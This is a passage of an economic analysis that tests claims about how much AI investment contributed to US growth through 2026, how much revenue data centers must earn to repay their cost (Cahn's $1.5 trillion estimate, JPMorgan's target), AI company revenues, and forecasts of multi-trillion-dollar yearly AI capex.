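| All of 2025 | Goldman Sachs | not given | "basically zero" |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Soto and colleagues | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues | 1.18 points, 56 percent | 0.73 points, 35 percent |
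| Year to the second quarter of 2026 | Knightley, of the bank ING | 44 to 50 percent | 36 percent |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Econbrowser | not given | about zero, without construction |

The Goldman Sachs figure comes from the bank's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, in remarks that Gizmodo reported. Other estimates for 2025 are higher. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* puts the contribution at 0.4 points as officially measured, or 0.6 if the investment missed by the statistics is included. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) also puts it at 0.4. Goldman Sachs itself estimated in 2025 that AI had added $160 billion to output since 2022, but that only $45 billion of this appeared in measured GDP.

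The share also depends on what counts as AI investment. Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* compares three definitions for the year to the second quarter of 2026. All information-processing equipment, software and data centers account for 50 percent of growth, but that equipment category includes medical instruments and photocopiers. Counting only computers and software lowers the share to 44 percent, and subtracting net imports of computers and chips lowers it to 36 percent. Knightley settles on about a third, since some of this spending would have happened without AI. His full-year result is less sensitive to the timing of imports than the quarterly figures are.

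### The third quarter of 2026

Growth of 4.3 percent in the third quarter at first seems to support the strong claim. Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that, in the government's first estimate, investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in information-processing equipment and 9.6 percent in software. The revision to 4.3 percent partly reflected still more business investment in AI.

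But imports rose too. The economist Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), finds that the subtraction for imported computers, parts and semiconductors roughly cancelled the contribution of computer and software investment. That means the quarter's strong growth came from consumer spending and other components. Chinn's comparison leaves out data center and power plant construction, most of which is domestic, so AI investment's net contribution was probably positive.

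The estimate of AI's contribution may be too low for another reason. The largest change from the second quarter was in inventories, according to James Hamilton in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). An imported server still in a warehouse counts as an import and as inventory, but not yet as equipment investment. If companies stockpiled imported equipment, subtracting all of it from completed investment understates AI's contribution.

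Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated in November that AI-related investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). That estimate is among the highest for 2026, but it equals only 30 percent of the third quarter's growth (own calculation).

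### What would have happened without the AI boom

Subtracting imports corrects the accounting, but a share of growth still does not measure how much growth AI investment caused. If nobody were building data centers, the electricians who wire them would have worked on something else, and lenders would have lent to other borrowers. Furman reasoned in 2025 that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and growth in other sectors might have made up about half of the loss. By that guess, growth in the first half of 2025 would have been about 0.9 percent without the boom (own calculation), rather than the 0.1 percent that headlines took from his post. Actual growth was 1.6 percent.

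Later data fit the idea that AI investment displaces other investment. Furman (2026) reports in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13 percent after adjusting for costs. One mechanism, according to the economist Dean Baker, is that businesses in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers. Baker (2026) also notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that computer prices rose at a 13.1 percent annual rate in the third quarter, which makes equipment more expensive for all other buyers.

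Some of the decline has other causes. Factory construction fell 22 percent, the steepest drop Furman lists, and Knightley links that sector's slump to the end of subsidies for semiconductor plants under the 2022 CHIPS Act. High mortgage rates have hurt home building. Many analysts blame AI borrowing for most of the past year's one-point rise in ten-year interest rates, but Baker suspects they rose because investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher.

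To estimate the whole effect, Furman ran the Federal Reserve's large economic model, FRB/US, with and without the boom. He measured the boom as spending on data centers and their equipment above the 2015–2022 trend. This excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed 75 percent of it was imported, including about 90 percent of the computers, 80 percent of the communications equipment and 10 percent of the construction. In the model, the Federal Reserve can raise interest rates when demand exceeds what the economy can produce.

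In the simulation, the buildout raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, close to the 0.33 percent that the import correction alone gives (a quarter of 1.3 percent). Shareholders also spent more because of the stock market gains that came with the boom, which brought the total to 0.6 percent. US output grew by somewhat more than 5 percent over the same nine quarters, so the buildout explains about a twentieth of the growth, and the buildout and stock gains together about a tenth (own calculation). Furman presents the simulated effects as the result of one model, and they leave out any productivity gains from AI.

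The stock market effect is the less certain part. Knightley estimates that households spend 1.5 cents of each dollar of new wealth. Their financial assets have risen by $33 trillion since late 2022, so he calculates $500 billion of extra spending. He spreads that over the whole period, which gives $144 billion a year, or 0.44 percent of GDP. But economists usually define this response as extra spending per year for as long as the wealth lasts, which would make the effect $500 billion every year, about 1.5 percent of GDP. Only part of this is due to AI. Furman attributes two fifths of the rise in US share values since ChatGPT's launch to seven companies central to the buildout, and two fifths of 1.5 percent is 0.6 percent (own calculation). This is twice the 0.3 percent that the stock gains add in Furman's simulation, which is reasonable agreement for such a rough calculation, especially one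 that ignores the response of interest rates.

### Building AI and gaining from its use

The strong claim also confuses spending on building AI with the benefit of using it. Building a data center adds to GDP even if the data center never serves a customer. When a law firm uses AI to review contracts in half the time, the economy can produce more, but AI investment doesn't rise. Furman's 92 percent measures only the effect of investment. If AI also made workers more productive in early 2025, the additional output was counted in what Furman called the rest of the economy.

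National totals so far show little sign that AI has raised productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small and that the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. Soto and colleagues find that productivity grows faster in industries where AI could affect more of the work, but the gap has been fairly steady over time, so AI probably did not create it. Furman believes that AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the evidence debatable.

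What people pay for AI is separate from both the investment in it and the benefit from it. Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey put current spending on AI computing power at roughly $250 billion a year, according to the Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog. That is about 0.8 percent of GDP, compared with the 2.5 percent that Furman counts for data centers and their equipment. Neither number measures how much more the buyers of AI produce with it.

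### The version that survives

AI-related investment is one of the fastest-growing parts of US spending. In the national accounts, it made up roughly a third of growth over the year to mid-2026, after subtracting imports. A better estimate of the share of growth it caused is about a tenth, though that figure depends on one model.

Sacks' prediction that the trend will continue is harder to defend, because a contribution to growth depends on how much spending rises, not on how high it is. If AI investment stayed at today's level, its contribution would be zero. To add 1.5 points a year before subtracting imports, as in early 2025, spending on equipment and software would have to rise from 4 percent of GDP to nearly 11 percent within five years, in an economy that otherwise grows 2 percent a year (own calculation). That would be more than half of all private investment today.

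Furman estimates that an end to the boom would slow the economy but not halt it. If data center spending returned to its old trend and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth in his simulation would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. The model assumes that a bust lowers growth by as much as an equivalent boom raises it, so it would understate the effect of a crash that also left banks and other lenders with large losses.

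## The claim that AI must earn $1.5 trillion to pay for one year of spending

Whether the AI boom lasts depends partly on whether its data centers earn back what they cost. The best-known estimate of how much they must earn is David Cahn's. He published the first version in 2023 on the website of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital and has updated it every year since. The latest version, *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026), estimates that paying for a single year of construction requires $1.5 trillion in revenue, or about 4.5 percent of US GDP.

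### The two doublings

Cahn starts with the data center revenue projected for the last quarter of the year at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI. He multiplies it by four to get an annual run rate. He doubles that figure to cover the rest of each data center, such as the building and the power supply. He then doubles it again because he assumes that companies selling AI services keep a 50 percent margin for other costs and profit, which leaves half of each dollar from customers to pay for the data center.

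Cahn gives only the result for July 2026, but dividing it by four shows that his starting figure was about $375 billion a year:

$375 billion × 2 × 2 = $1,500 billion.

Cahn gets the same answer another way. Forecasts put data center capex by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, at about $750 billion this year, and doubling that for the margin gives $1.5 trillion. Both methods use the same 50 percent margin, so their agreement supports only the first doubling. They also cover different purchases, since Nvidia has many customers besides the hyperscalers and the hyperscalers buy chips from other suppliers. He expects the Nvidia method to fall increasingly short as companies use more of those other chips and as memory gets more expensive.

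The meaning of the two doublings has changed since 2023. In Cahn's *AI's $200B Question* (September 2023), the first doubling covered the energy that chips consume and the second covered the end user's margin, with no profit for the cloud company. In Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* (June 2024), the first doubling also covered buildings and backup generators. In the 2026 version, the first doubling covers only capex, and the cloud company and the AI company share the 50 percent margin, out of which they must now pay for electricity.

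A shared margin of 50 percent is modest, because the cloud company and the AI company each keep only about 29 percent. If each kept 50 percent, the requirement would be $3 trillion (own calculation). Anthropic's accounts offer a partial test. In the second quarter of 2026, the company took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). That is a margin of 52 percent, close to Cahn's figure, but the $5.6 billion already includes any profit the cloud companies made. If they kept 30 percent, Cahn's requirement would rise to about $2.1 trillion (own calculation).

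### A lifetime total and a yearly target

The $1.5 trillion is the total revenue that one year's worth of equipment must bring in over its working life, but it is easy to mistake for a yearly target. TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's David Cahn* (2025), a summary of an interview, mislabels the $600 billion in the 2024 version of the claim as "annual revenue." Spread over five years, $600 billion is $120 billion a year.

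The same conversion reduces the 2026 version to $300 billion a year. The table shows how the figure changes with the equipment's lifespan, the margin and the return investors require. Repaying $750 billion over five years takes $150 billion a year with no return to investors and $198 billion a year with a 10 percent annual return. At a 50 percent margin, the revenue needed is twice as much in either case.

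| Equipment life | 50 percent margin, no return | 50 percent margin, 10 percent return | 30 percent margin, no return | 30 percent margin, 10 percent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $500 billion a year | $603 billion | $357 billion | $431 billion |
| Five years | $300 billion | $396 billion | $214 billion | $283 billion |
| Six years | $250 billion | $344 billion | $179 billion | $246 billion |

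(Own calculations, for $750 billion of capex.)

A lower margin reduces the revenue needed, because more of each dollar goes toward the data center. This holds only if electricity, salaries and research cost no more than the remaining 30 percent of revenue.

People who quote $1.5 trillion as a yearly target would be right if spending continued at the same pace. Suppose companies spend $750 billion every year on equipment that lasts five years. Five generations of equipment then run at the same time, and each must earn $300 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion in total. If the equipment lasts three years, three generations must each earn $500 billion a year, and the total is the same.

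The industry has not reached that point, because earlier generations were much cheaper. Spread over five-year lives, Cahn's four versions require annual revenue of $40 billion, $120 billion, $168 billion and $300 billion, a total of $628 billion (own calculation). Cahn instead adds up the lifetime figures and gets roughly $3 trillion. He notes that it would be better to base the sum on each year's actual purchases than on run-rates, which exceed purchases when sales are growing.

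### JPMorgan's $650 billion a year

JPMorgan Chase estimated a different revenue target in November 2025. According to its report, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, a 10 percent return on the AI investment it modeled through 2030 would require about $650 billion of annual revenue "into perpetuity." The bank equated this to $34.72 a month from every iPhone user.

The $650 billion figure applies to about $5 trillion of planned spending, but JPMorgan itself has since quoted it loosely. *How is AI being monetized?* (Aliaga, 2026), a note from the bank's asset management arm, ties it to "current AI investments" and puts hyperscaler capex for the year at $533 billion. Earning $650 billion a year on $533 billion would be a return far above 10 percent. JPMorgan has also raised its estimate of planned spending from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion (Fortune, 2026), which would raise the revenue target to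 about $700 billion if it grew in proportion (own calculation).

Even as originally worded, the target looks too low. A 10 percent return on $5.1 trillion is $510 billion a year, which would leave $140 billion for electricity, staff and new chips. Tully puts chips and other gear at around 80 percent of the cost of a data center. If that gear lasts five years, replacing it would cost about $800 billion a year (own calculation). JPMorgan's figure is high enough only if the equipment hardly wears out, or if "revenue" means what remains after upkeep and replacement. By Cahn's method, $5.1 trillion spent evenly over five years would need about $2 trillion a year, three times JPMorgan's figure. The difference comes from Cahn's margin and from equipment life, and neither method involves a forecast of how useful AI will be.

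### What the AI companies earn

Anthropic disclosed its quarterly accounts in October 2026 in a prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, and added the third quarter in an amended version in November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the quarterly figures are unaudited. OpenAI's figures come from press reports on what it told investors, which Dina (2026) collected in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

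| Revenue | Third quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.4 billion | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| OpenAI | about $3.4 billion | about $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Both | about $4.8 billion | about $10.4 billion | $18.3 billion | $27.0 billion |

(Anthropic's first quarter is its first-half revenue minus the second quarter. We worked out OpenAI's two earlier figures from reported growth rates.)

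Run-rates make these companies look larger than their accounts do. Anthropic's run-rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), but it booked only about $4.6 billion in revenue that year. Neither number is wrong, because a company growing this fast earns much more revenue in the last month of the year than in an average month.

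Neither company comfortably covers its costs. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after spending $5.0 billion on expensive short-term computing and taking a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue.

Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). If computing continues to take about half of revenue, the first amount implies about $140 billion of revenue over that year, twice the current pace (own calculation). But Anthropic's customers have made no matching promise to spend. About 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to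 use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

### Counting each dollar once

Cahn's requirement concerns what final customers pay, so adding up every AI company's revenue would overstate how much of it the industry has met. Suppose a bank spends $100 on Claude through Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and Amazon's commission as an expense. Amazon and Google kept about 16% of such sales in 2025, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026). Anthropic also spends about $50 of the $100 on computing. If it bought all of that from Amazon, the two companies together would report $166 of revenue from a customer who paid $100 (own calculation).

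Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales that partners make. This is why news outlets reported its annualized revenue as $70 billion in September and $50 billion in October, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The larger number was an attempt to count OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic counts its own. It is better for Cahn's test, since a customer's whole payment can help to pay for data centers no matter which company keeps it. But an estimate that also includes Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models needs the smaller number, to avoid counting the same sales twice. The choice matters much less for Anthropic, because about 47 percent of its 2025 revenue came through the Amazon and Google clouds, and leaving out their 16 percent share of those sales would lower the total by only 8 percent (own calculation).

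The cloud companies' own results are harder to use. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rose 48 percent to $33.2 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). That includes ordinary storage and computing unrelated to AI, as well as money from the AI companies. The German technology site dasTECHNO reports in *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) that OpenAI alone paid Microsoft about $10 billion in the quarter. The amount is plausible because OpenAI's revenue and adjusted loss together imply costs of about $21 billion.

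OpenAI's customers paid less than half of those costs, and investors covered the rest. A cloud company's revenue can therefore include money that came from an AI company's investors rather than its customers. The investor and the cloud company may be the same firm. For example, some of the companies Anthropic pays for computing are also its shareholders and lenders (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

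### How fast revenue must grow

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year. OpenAI's is $40 billion, or $56 billion if we add partner sales in the same proportion that turns $50 billion into $70 billion. Together the two companies' customers pay about $125 billion a year (own calculation). Google, Microsoft and many smaller companies sell AI services too. If their customers pay another $125 billion, the total is $250 billion. Companies also use some AI chips to earn money indirectly, for example by choosing which advertisements people see, and that income is counted as advertising revenue.

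The next table compares both starting points with three targets. The calculation for Cahn's method assumes that capex stays at $750 billion a year and that equipment starts earning the year after purchase and lasts five years.

| Target | Yearly growth needed from $125 billion | Yearly growth needed from $250 billion |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's $650 billion a year, by 2030 | 51 percent | 27 percent |
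| Cahn's $1.5 trillion a year, by 2031 | 64 percent | 43 percent |
| Enough revenue over 2027–2031 to repay all equipment on schedule | 85 percent | 55 percent |

(Own calculations.)

The last target is higher than the one above it because revenue starts so far below the required pace. On Cahn's method, the equipment in use must bring in $5.6 trillion over those five years. Revenue growing 64 percent a year from $125 billion would reach the required pace in the final year but would total only $3.5 trillion over the five years.

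Growth of 64 percent a year is about 13 percent a quarter. The two companies' combined revenue rose 48 percent in the third quarter and more than fivefold over the year, so they are growing much faster than any of the targets requires. The difficulty is sustaining the required growth for five years. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, and it tells investors to expect further slowing. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

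Investors have already bet on growth of this kind. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify the $965 billion valuation it received in May. To reach that, Anthropic would have to grow 50 to 60 percent a year from its third-quarter pace (own calculation).

Revenue of $1.5 trillion a year would be about 1.25 percent of world GDP, and customers will pay that much only if AI is worth at least as much to them. If Acemoglu's productivity gain of 0.66 percent, one of the lowest forecasts, applied to the whole world, AI would leave its users about $0.8 trillion a year better off after they had paid for it. AI would then create $2.3 trillion of value a year, and its sellers would collect about two thirds of it (own calculation). Sellers who compete on price rarely keep that much, so AI companies would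 probably need a larger productivity gain than Acemoglu forecasts to earn back spending at this level.

### Equipment life and falling prices

All these figures assume that equipment earns the same amount every year until it wears out. Cahn thinks it will lose value much sooner. In 2024 he pointed to Nvidia's planned B100 chip, which was to be 2.5 times as powerful as its predecessor and cost 25 percent more. That is twice the computing per dollar, so the owner of an older chip would have to cut prices to compete. If revenue from a generation of chips falls by 30 percent a year, that generation must earn $541 billion in its first year, instead of $300 billion, to reach $1.5 trillion in five years (own calculation).

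Cahn also argues that computing has become a commodity, sold by the hour by many similar companies. In such a business, competition tends to push prices down toward the cost of running the machines, as it has with airlines. He was answering critics who compared data centers with railroads, which lost many investors their money but left behind useful track. He said that a data center's owner usually can't set prices the way the owner of the only rail line between two cities can.

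In their accounts, cloud companies generally spread the cost of servers over five or six years. Buildings last for decades but are a small part of the cost, so the yearly requirement depends almost entirely on how long chips stay worth renting. If chips and other equipment make up 80 percent of the $750 billion and last five years, while the rest lasts twenty, the requirement falls from $300 billion to $255 billion. If the equipment lasts only three years, it rises to $415 billion (own calculation).

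The evidence so far favors longer chip lives. Anthropic paid significantly more for short-term computing than for similar capacity under its long contracts, which is a sign of shortage. When buyers cannot get enough new chips, they keep paying for old ones. That could change quickly if supply caught up, because a chip's useful life depends at least as much on demand as on its hardware.

Lower prices have also had a mild effect on revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters, while its total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. OpenAI cut prices aggressively, and its revenue still grew by almost half. Lower prices raise revenue when usage grows by a larger factor than prices fall, as it has for both companies.

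### The record of the four versions

Cahn has published several versions of his estimate, so they can be compared with what followed. For each version, the table gives the yearly revenue needed to pay for all equipment bought up to then, assuming it lasts five years, and the revenue of the leading AI companies at about that time. For the first two versions, the company revenue is OpenAI's alone, because OpenAI then earned most of the industry's revenue.

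| Version | Lifetime revenue for that year's equipment | Yearly revenue needed by all equipment so far | Actual revenue, at a yearly rate | Needed ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $200 billion | $40 billion | $1 billion | 40 |
| June 2024 | $600 billion | $160 billion | $3.4 billion | 47 |
| June 2025 | $840 billion | $328 billion | about $19 billion | 17 |
| July 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $628 billion | about $108 billion | 6 |

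(The last three columns are own calculations, except OpenAI's revenue in 2023 and 2024, which is Cahn's.)

Since 2024, the revenue needed has risen fourfold and actual revenue about thirtyfold. The gap between them has still widened, from about $160 billion a year to about $520 billion, because actual revenue started so low.

Cahn himself stated the gap in a way that was more generous to the industry. In 2023 he assumed that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple would each earn $10 billion a year from AI and that six other companies would each earn $5 billion. He subtracted the total from $200 billion and called the result a "$125B+ hole." In 2024 he put the hole at $500 billion. Subtracting yearly revenue from a lifetime requirement makes sense only if construction continues at a constant pace, and the subtraction may be one reason readers took the headline numbers for yearly targets.

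Cahn's broader warning has not come true so far. In his 2023 post, he wrote that companies were building too much computing capacity and predicted a glut. Three years later, a shortage was forcing Anthropic to pay extra for computing. Cahn writes that the estimate has been "consistent and predictive" across both methods, but the methods agree only on how much companies spend. They don't show when a revenue shortfall would stop the spending.

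By 2026 he had become more optimistic about revenue. He wrote that AI coding offers a clearer path to earning back the cost of data centers than anything available when he began, and that everyone should be in awe of Anthropic's growth. He still thinks that justifying the numbers will take another advance as important as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, or o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Raising revenue from $125 billion to the $628 billion a year needed to pay for existing equipment would take about seven more companies of Anthropic's present size (own calculation).

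## The claim that AI spending will reach several trillion dollars a year

Cahn's calculation starts from what companies spend on data centers now, but some people in the industry expect that spending to multiply. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the AI industry would reach "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029."

### What Amodei counts

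Amodei worked out the figure aloud from gigawatts of data center capacity. He guessed that the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that the amount would triple each year after that, which gives about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. He estimated that each gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

That is the yearly cost of using a gigawatt of computing. The chip analyst Dylan Patel gives a similar figure, roughly $10 billion, for renting one. Building one costs much more. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs study (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), assumes $80,500 for each chip with its share of the server, 3 kilowatts of power per chip, $15 million per megawatt for the data center and $2,500 per kilowatt for new power supply. These add up to about $45 billion per gigawatt (own calculation). At that price, 10 to 15 gigawatts cost $450 billion to $675 billion, which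 is close to what companies are spending this year. At Amodei's price, they would cost at most $225 billion.

By Amodei's figures, all the capacity built from 2026 on would cost its users $1.5 trillion to $2.2 trillion a year in 2028 and $4.5 trillion to $6.7 trillion in 2029, which is consistent with his claim. But building 100 gigawatts in 2028 would cost $4.5 trillion, and building 300 in 2029 would cost $13.5 trillion, about a tenth of world output (own calculation). The claim about yearly costs therefore depends on much higher spending on construction. Amodei does not expect the tripling to last. He thinks the economy may grow 10 to 20 percent a year, and that computing cannot outgrow it forever.

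Others have understood him to mean spending on construction. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) quotes the phrase as a forecast of infrastructure spending. The rest of this section tests that reading, taking "several trillion" to mean at least $2 trillion of capex a year.

### Where spending stands

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan $720 billion to $740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), up from about $640 billion planned in January. Amazon plans $220 billion, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, slightly more than the $400 billion that IEEE ComSoc (2025), a society of communications engineers, reported that November. Their 2026 plans are therefore about 1.8 times their 2025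 spending. In the latest quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

These totals leave out some of the construction. For example, Meta owns only 20 percent of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and will rent them when they open. Most of that $41 billion may never appear in Meta's capex.

The companies have also signed contracts for later years. In July, Bloomberg counted $2.4 trillion of commitments at the same four companies, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. By the end of October, Bloomberg counted $3.2 trillion for those four and Oracle, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported. Of this, $1.3 trillion was for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier.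 Some of the money is for things other than AI, such as Meta's consumer devices and the content that Alphabet and Amazon license.

Some of the leases in the $3.2 trillion of commitments run for up to 30 years. If the companies pay for the leases over 15 years and for everything else over four, the commitments come to about $560 billion a year (own calculation). That is less than the companies are spending now, so the commitments do not imply spending of several trillion a year.

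### Extending the trend

If the four companies' capex keeps growing 1.8-fold a year, it will reach $2.4 trillion in 2028 and $4.3 trillion in 2029. The 2028 figure is more than the roughly $2 trillion that Fitzgerald says the four have ever spent.

| Year | Capex | Share of US GDP | Share of US private investment | Capex compared with the companies' cash flow | Share of world saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
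| 2026 | $0.74 trillion | 2.2 percent | 12 percent | 1.1 times | 2.5 percent |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 3.8 percent | 21 percent | 1.7 times | 4 percent |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion | 6.6 percent | 36 percent | 2.6 times | 7 percent |
| 2029 | $4.3 trillion | 11 percent | 62 percent | 3.9 times | 12 percent |

(Own calculations. GDP, investment and saving grow 5 percent a year from 2026, before adjusting for inflation. World saving starts at a round $30 trillion, a quarter of world output. Cash flow starts at $644 billion after dividends and grows 20 percent a year.)

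The cash flow figure comes from the rating agency Moody's, as reported in 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026), and covers the twelve months to June. It includes two more companies, Oracle and the data center operator CoreWeave, so the comparison makes the four companies' finances look slightly better than they are. The US shares are somewhat too high because the companies also build abroad.

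World saving is large enough to fund the spending in every row of the table, but the comparison with US investment is tighter. If the extra AI spending in 2029 came on top of all other investment, private investment would rise from 17 or 18 percent of GDP to about 27 percent (own calculation), well above any level in the postwar period. If it replaced other investment instead, Americans would have to cut more than half of their current spending on homes, factories and ordinary equipment.

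None of the forecasters cited here expects the 1.8-fold pace to last through 2027. Moody's expects the capex of its six companies to rise from $800 billion to over $1 trillion. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for the five largest, 44 percent more than in 2026. The research firm TrendForce expects 60 percent growth, to more than $1.5 trillion, at nine companies including ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

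Forecasts show slower growth in later years. 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026) reports that S&P Global Market Intelligence expects the five largest American companies' capex to total $5.8 trillion for 2026 through 2030. If they spend $0.8 trillion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, that leaves an average of only $1.3 trillion a year for 2028 through 2030 (own calculation). The forecast total was $5.3 trillion as recently as August, so $5.8 trillion is not a firm ceiling.

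The growth needed to reach several trillion dollars a year depends on which companies are counted. The four companies' capex must grow 64 percent a year to reach $2 trillion in 2028, or 39 percent a year to reach it in 2029. If TrendForce is right about 2027, its nine companies need only about 15 percent a year after that to reach $2 trillion in 2029 (own calculation). So $2 trillion for the whole industry by 2029 is quite plausible, while $4 trillion would require the present pace of growth to continue for three more years.

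### Railways and telecoms

Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of US GDP in the late 1990s, according to Wachter and Wachter. AI investment passed that level this year. Railway investment peaked at roughly 6 percent of national output, by a common estimate, in Britain in the 1840s and in the United States after the Civil War. AI capex of $2.4 trillion in 2028 would slightly exceed that share, and $4.3 trillion in 2029 would be nearly twice as much.

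A railway boom is therefore a precedent for a little over $2 trillion a year, but not for $4 trillion. Railway track also lasts much longer than AI chips. Wachter and Wachter note that American track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and kept growing until 1916. Owners eventually abandoned about 63 percent of it, but only decades later, after traffic had moved to cars and highways. AI chips last only a few years, so a company that stops spending soon has much less computing to sell. If the equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, keeping $4 trillion of it in place costs $1 trillion a year.

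### Goldman Sachs's supply-side model

Lee and Greenbaum estimate that yearly AI capex will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, for a total of $7.6 trillion over the period. They begin with Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's data center revenue and assume that Nvidia gets 75 percent of all spending on AI computing. They then add the cost of the buildings and power supply that the chips need, allowing for some existing space. They call the result a framework for testing assumptions, not a forecast.

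It almost matches the four companies' plans for 2026, although it covers all buyers of AI equipment and leaves out things like Amazon's warehouses. After 2026, Lee and Greenbaum's path implies average growth of 16 percent a year, which would give about $1.2 trillion in 2029. The extrapolated trend gives 3.6 times as much for that year (own calculation).

The spending total depends most on four assumptions: how long chips last, what data centers cost, which chips buyers choose, and how long shortages delay construction. Changing them cannot close the gap. If a data center cost $19 million per megawatt instead of $15 million, a gigawatt would cost about 9 percent more. If chips lasted three years instead of five, buyers with a fleet of constant size would buy two thirds more chips each year. Together these changes multiply spending by only about 1.5 (own calculation), because the extra chips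 replace old ones and need no extra buildings or power supply. Delays mostly postpone spending, and cheaper chips from Nvidia's rivals lower it only if buyers don't respond by using more computing.

Most of the gap therefore comes from how fast chip purchases grow. Lee and Greenbaum take that growth from analysts' estimates, as of March 2026, of one supplier's sales, and deliberately leave out demand for AI. If TrendForce's forecast is right, nine companies will spend nearly as much in 2027 as Lee and Greenbaum's path reaches in 2031, though TrendForce's figure includes all of the companies' capital spending. The extrapolation takes its growth rate from a single year. Neither method includes a reason why customers would pay for that much computing.

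### Working backwards from the investment

Wachter and Wachter work backwards from the spending instead. They assume the companies are not wasting money, and ask how much more productive AI must have become to justify what the companies are building.

The five largest companies spent $155 billion on capex in 2022, before the boom. If that spending only replaced equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year, they owned equipment worth 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion. In a standard growth model, a company buys equipment until the last dollar spent earns only its cost, so if productivity rises by a factor *m*, the company wants *m* times as much equipment.

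Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, the companies must then do three things:

- replace a quarter of the old equipment, which costs 0.25 × $620 billion;
- expand to the new size, which costs (*m* − 1) × $620 billion;
- replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the three remaining years, which costs 0.75 × *m* × $620 billion.

Actual and projected capex for those years comes to $2,452 billion. Setting the sum equal to that gives

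*m* = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 = 2.69.

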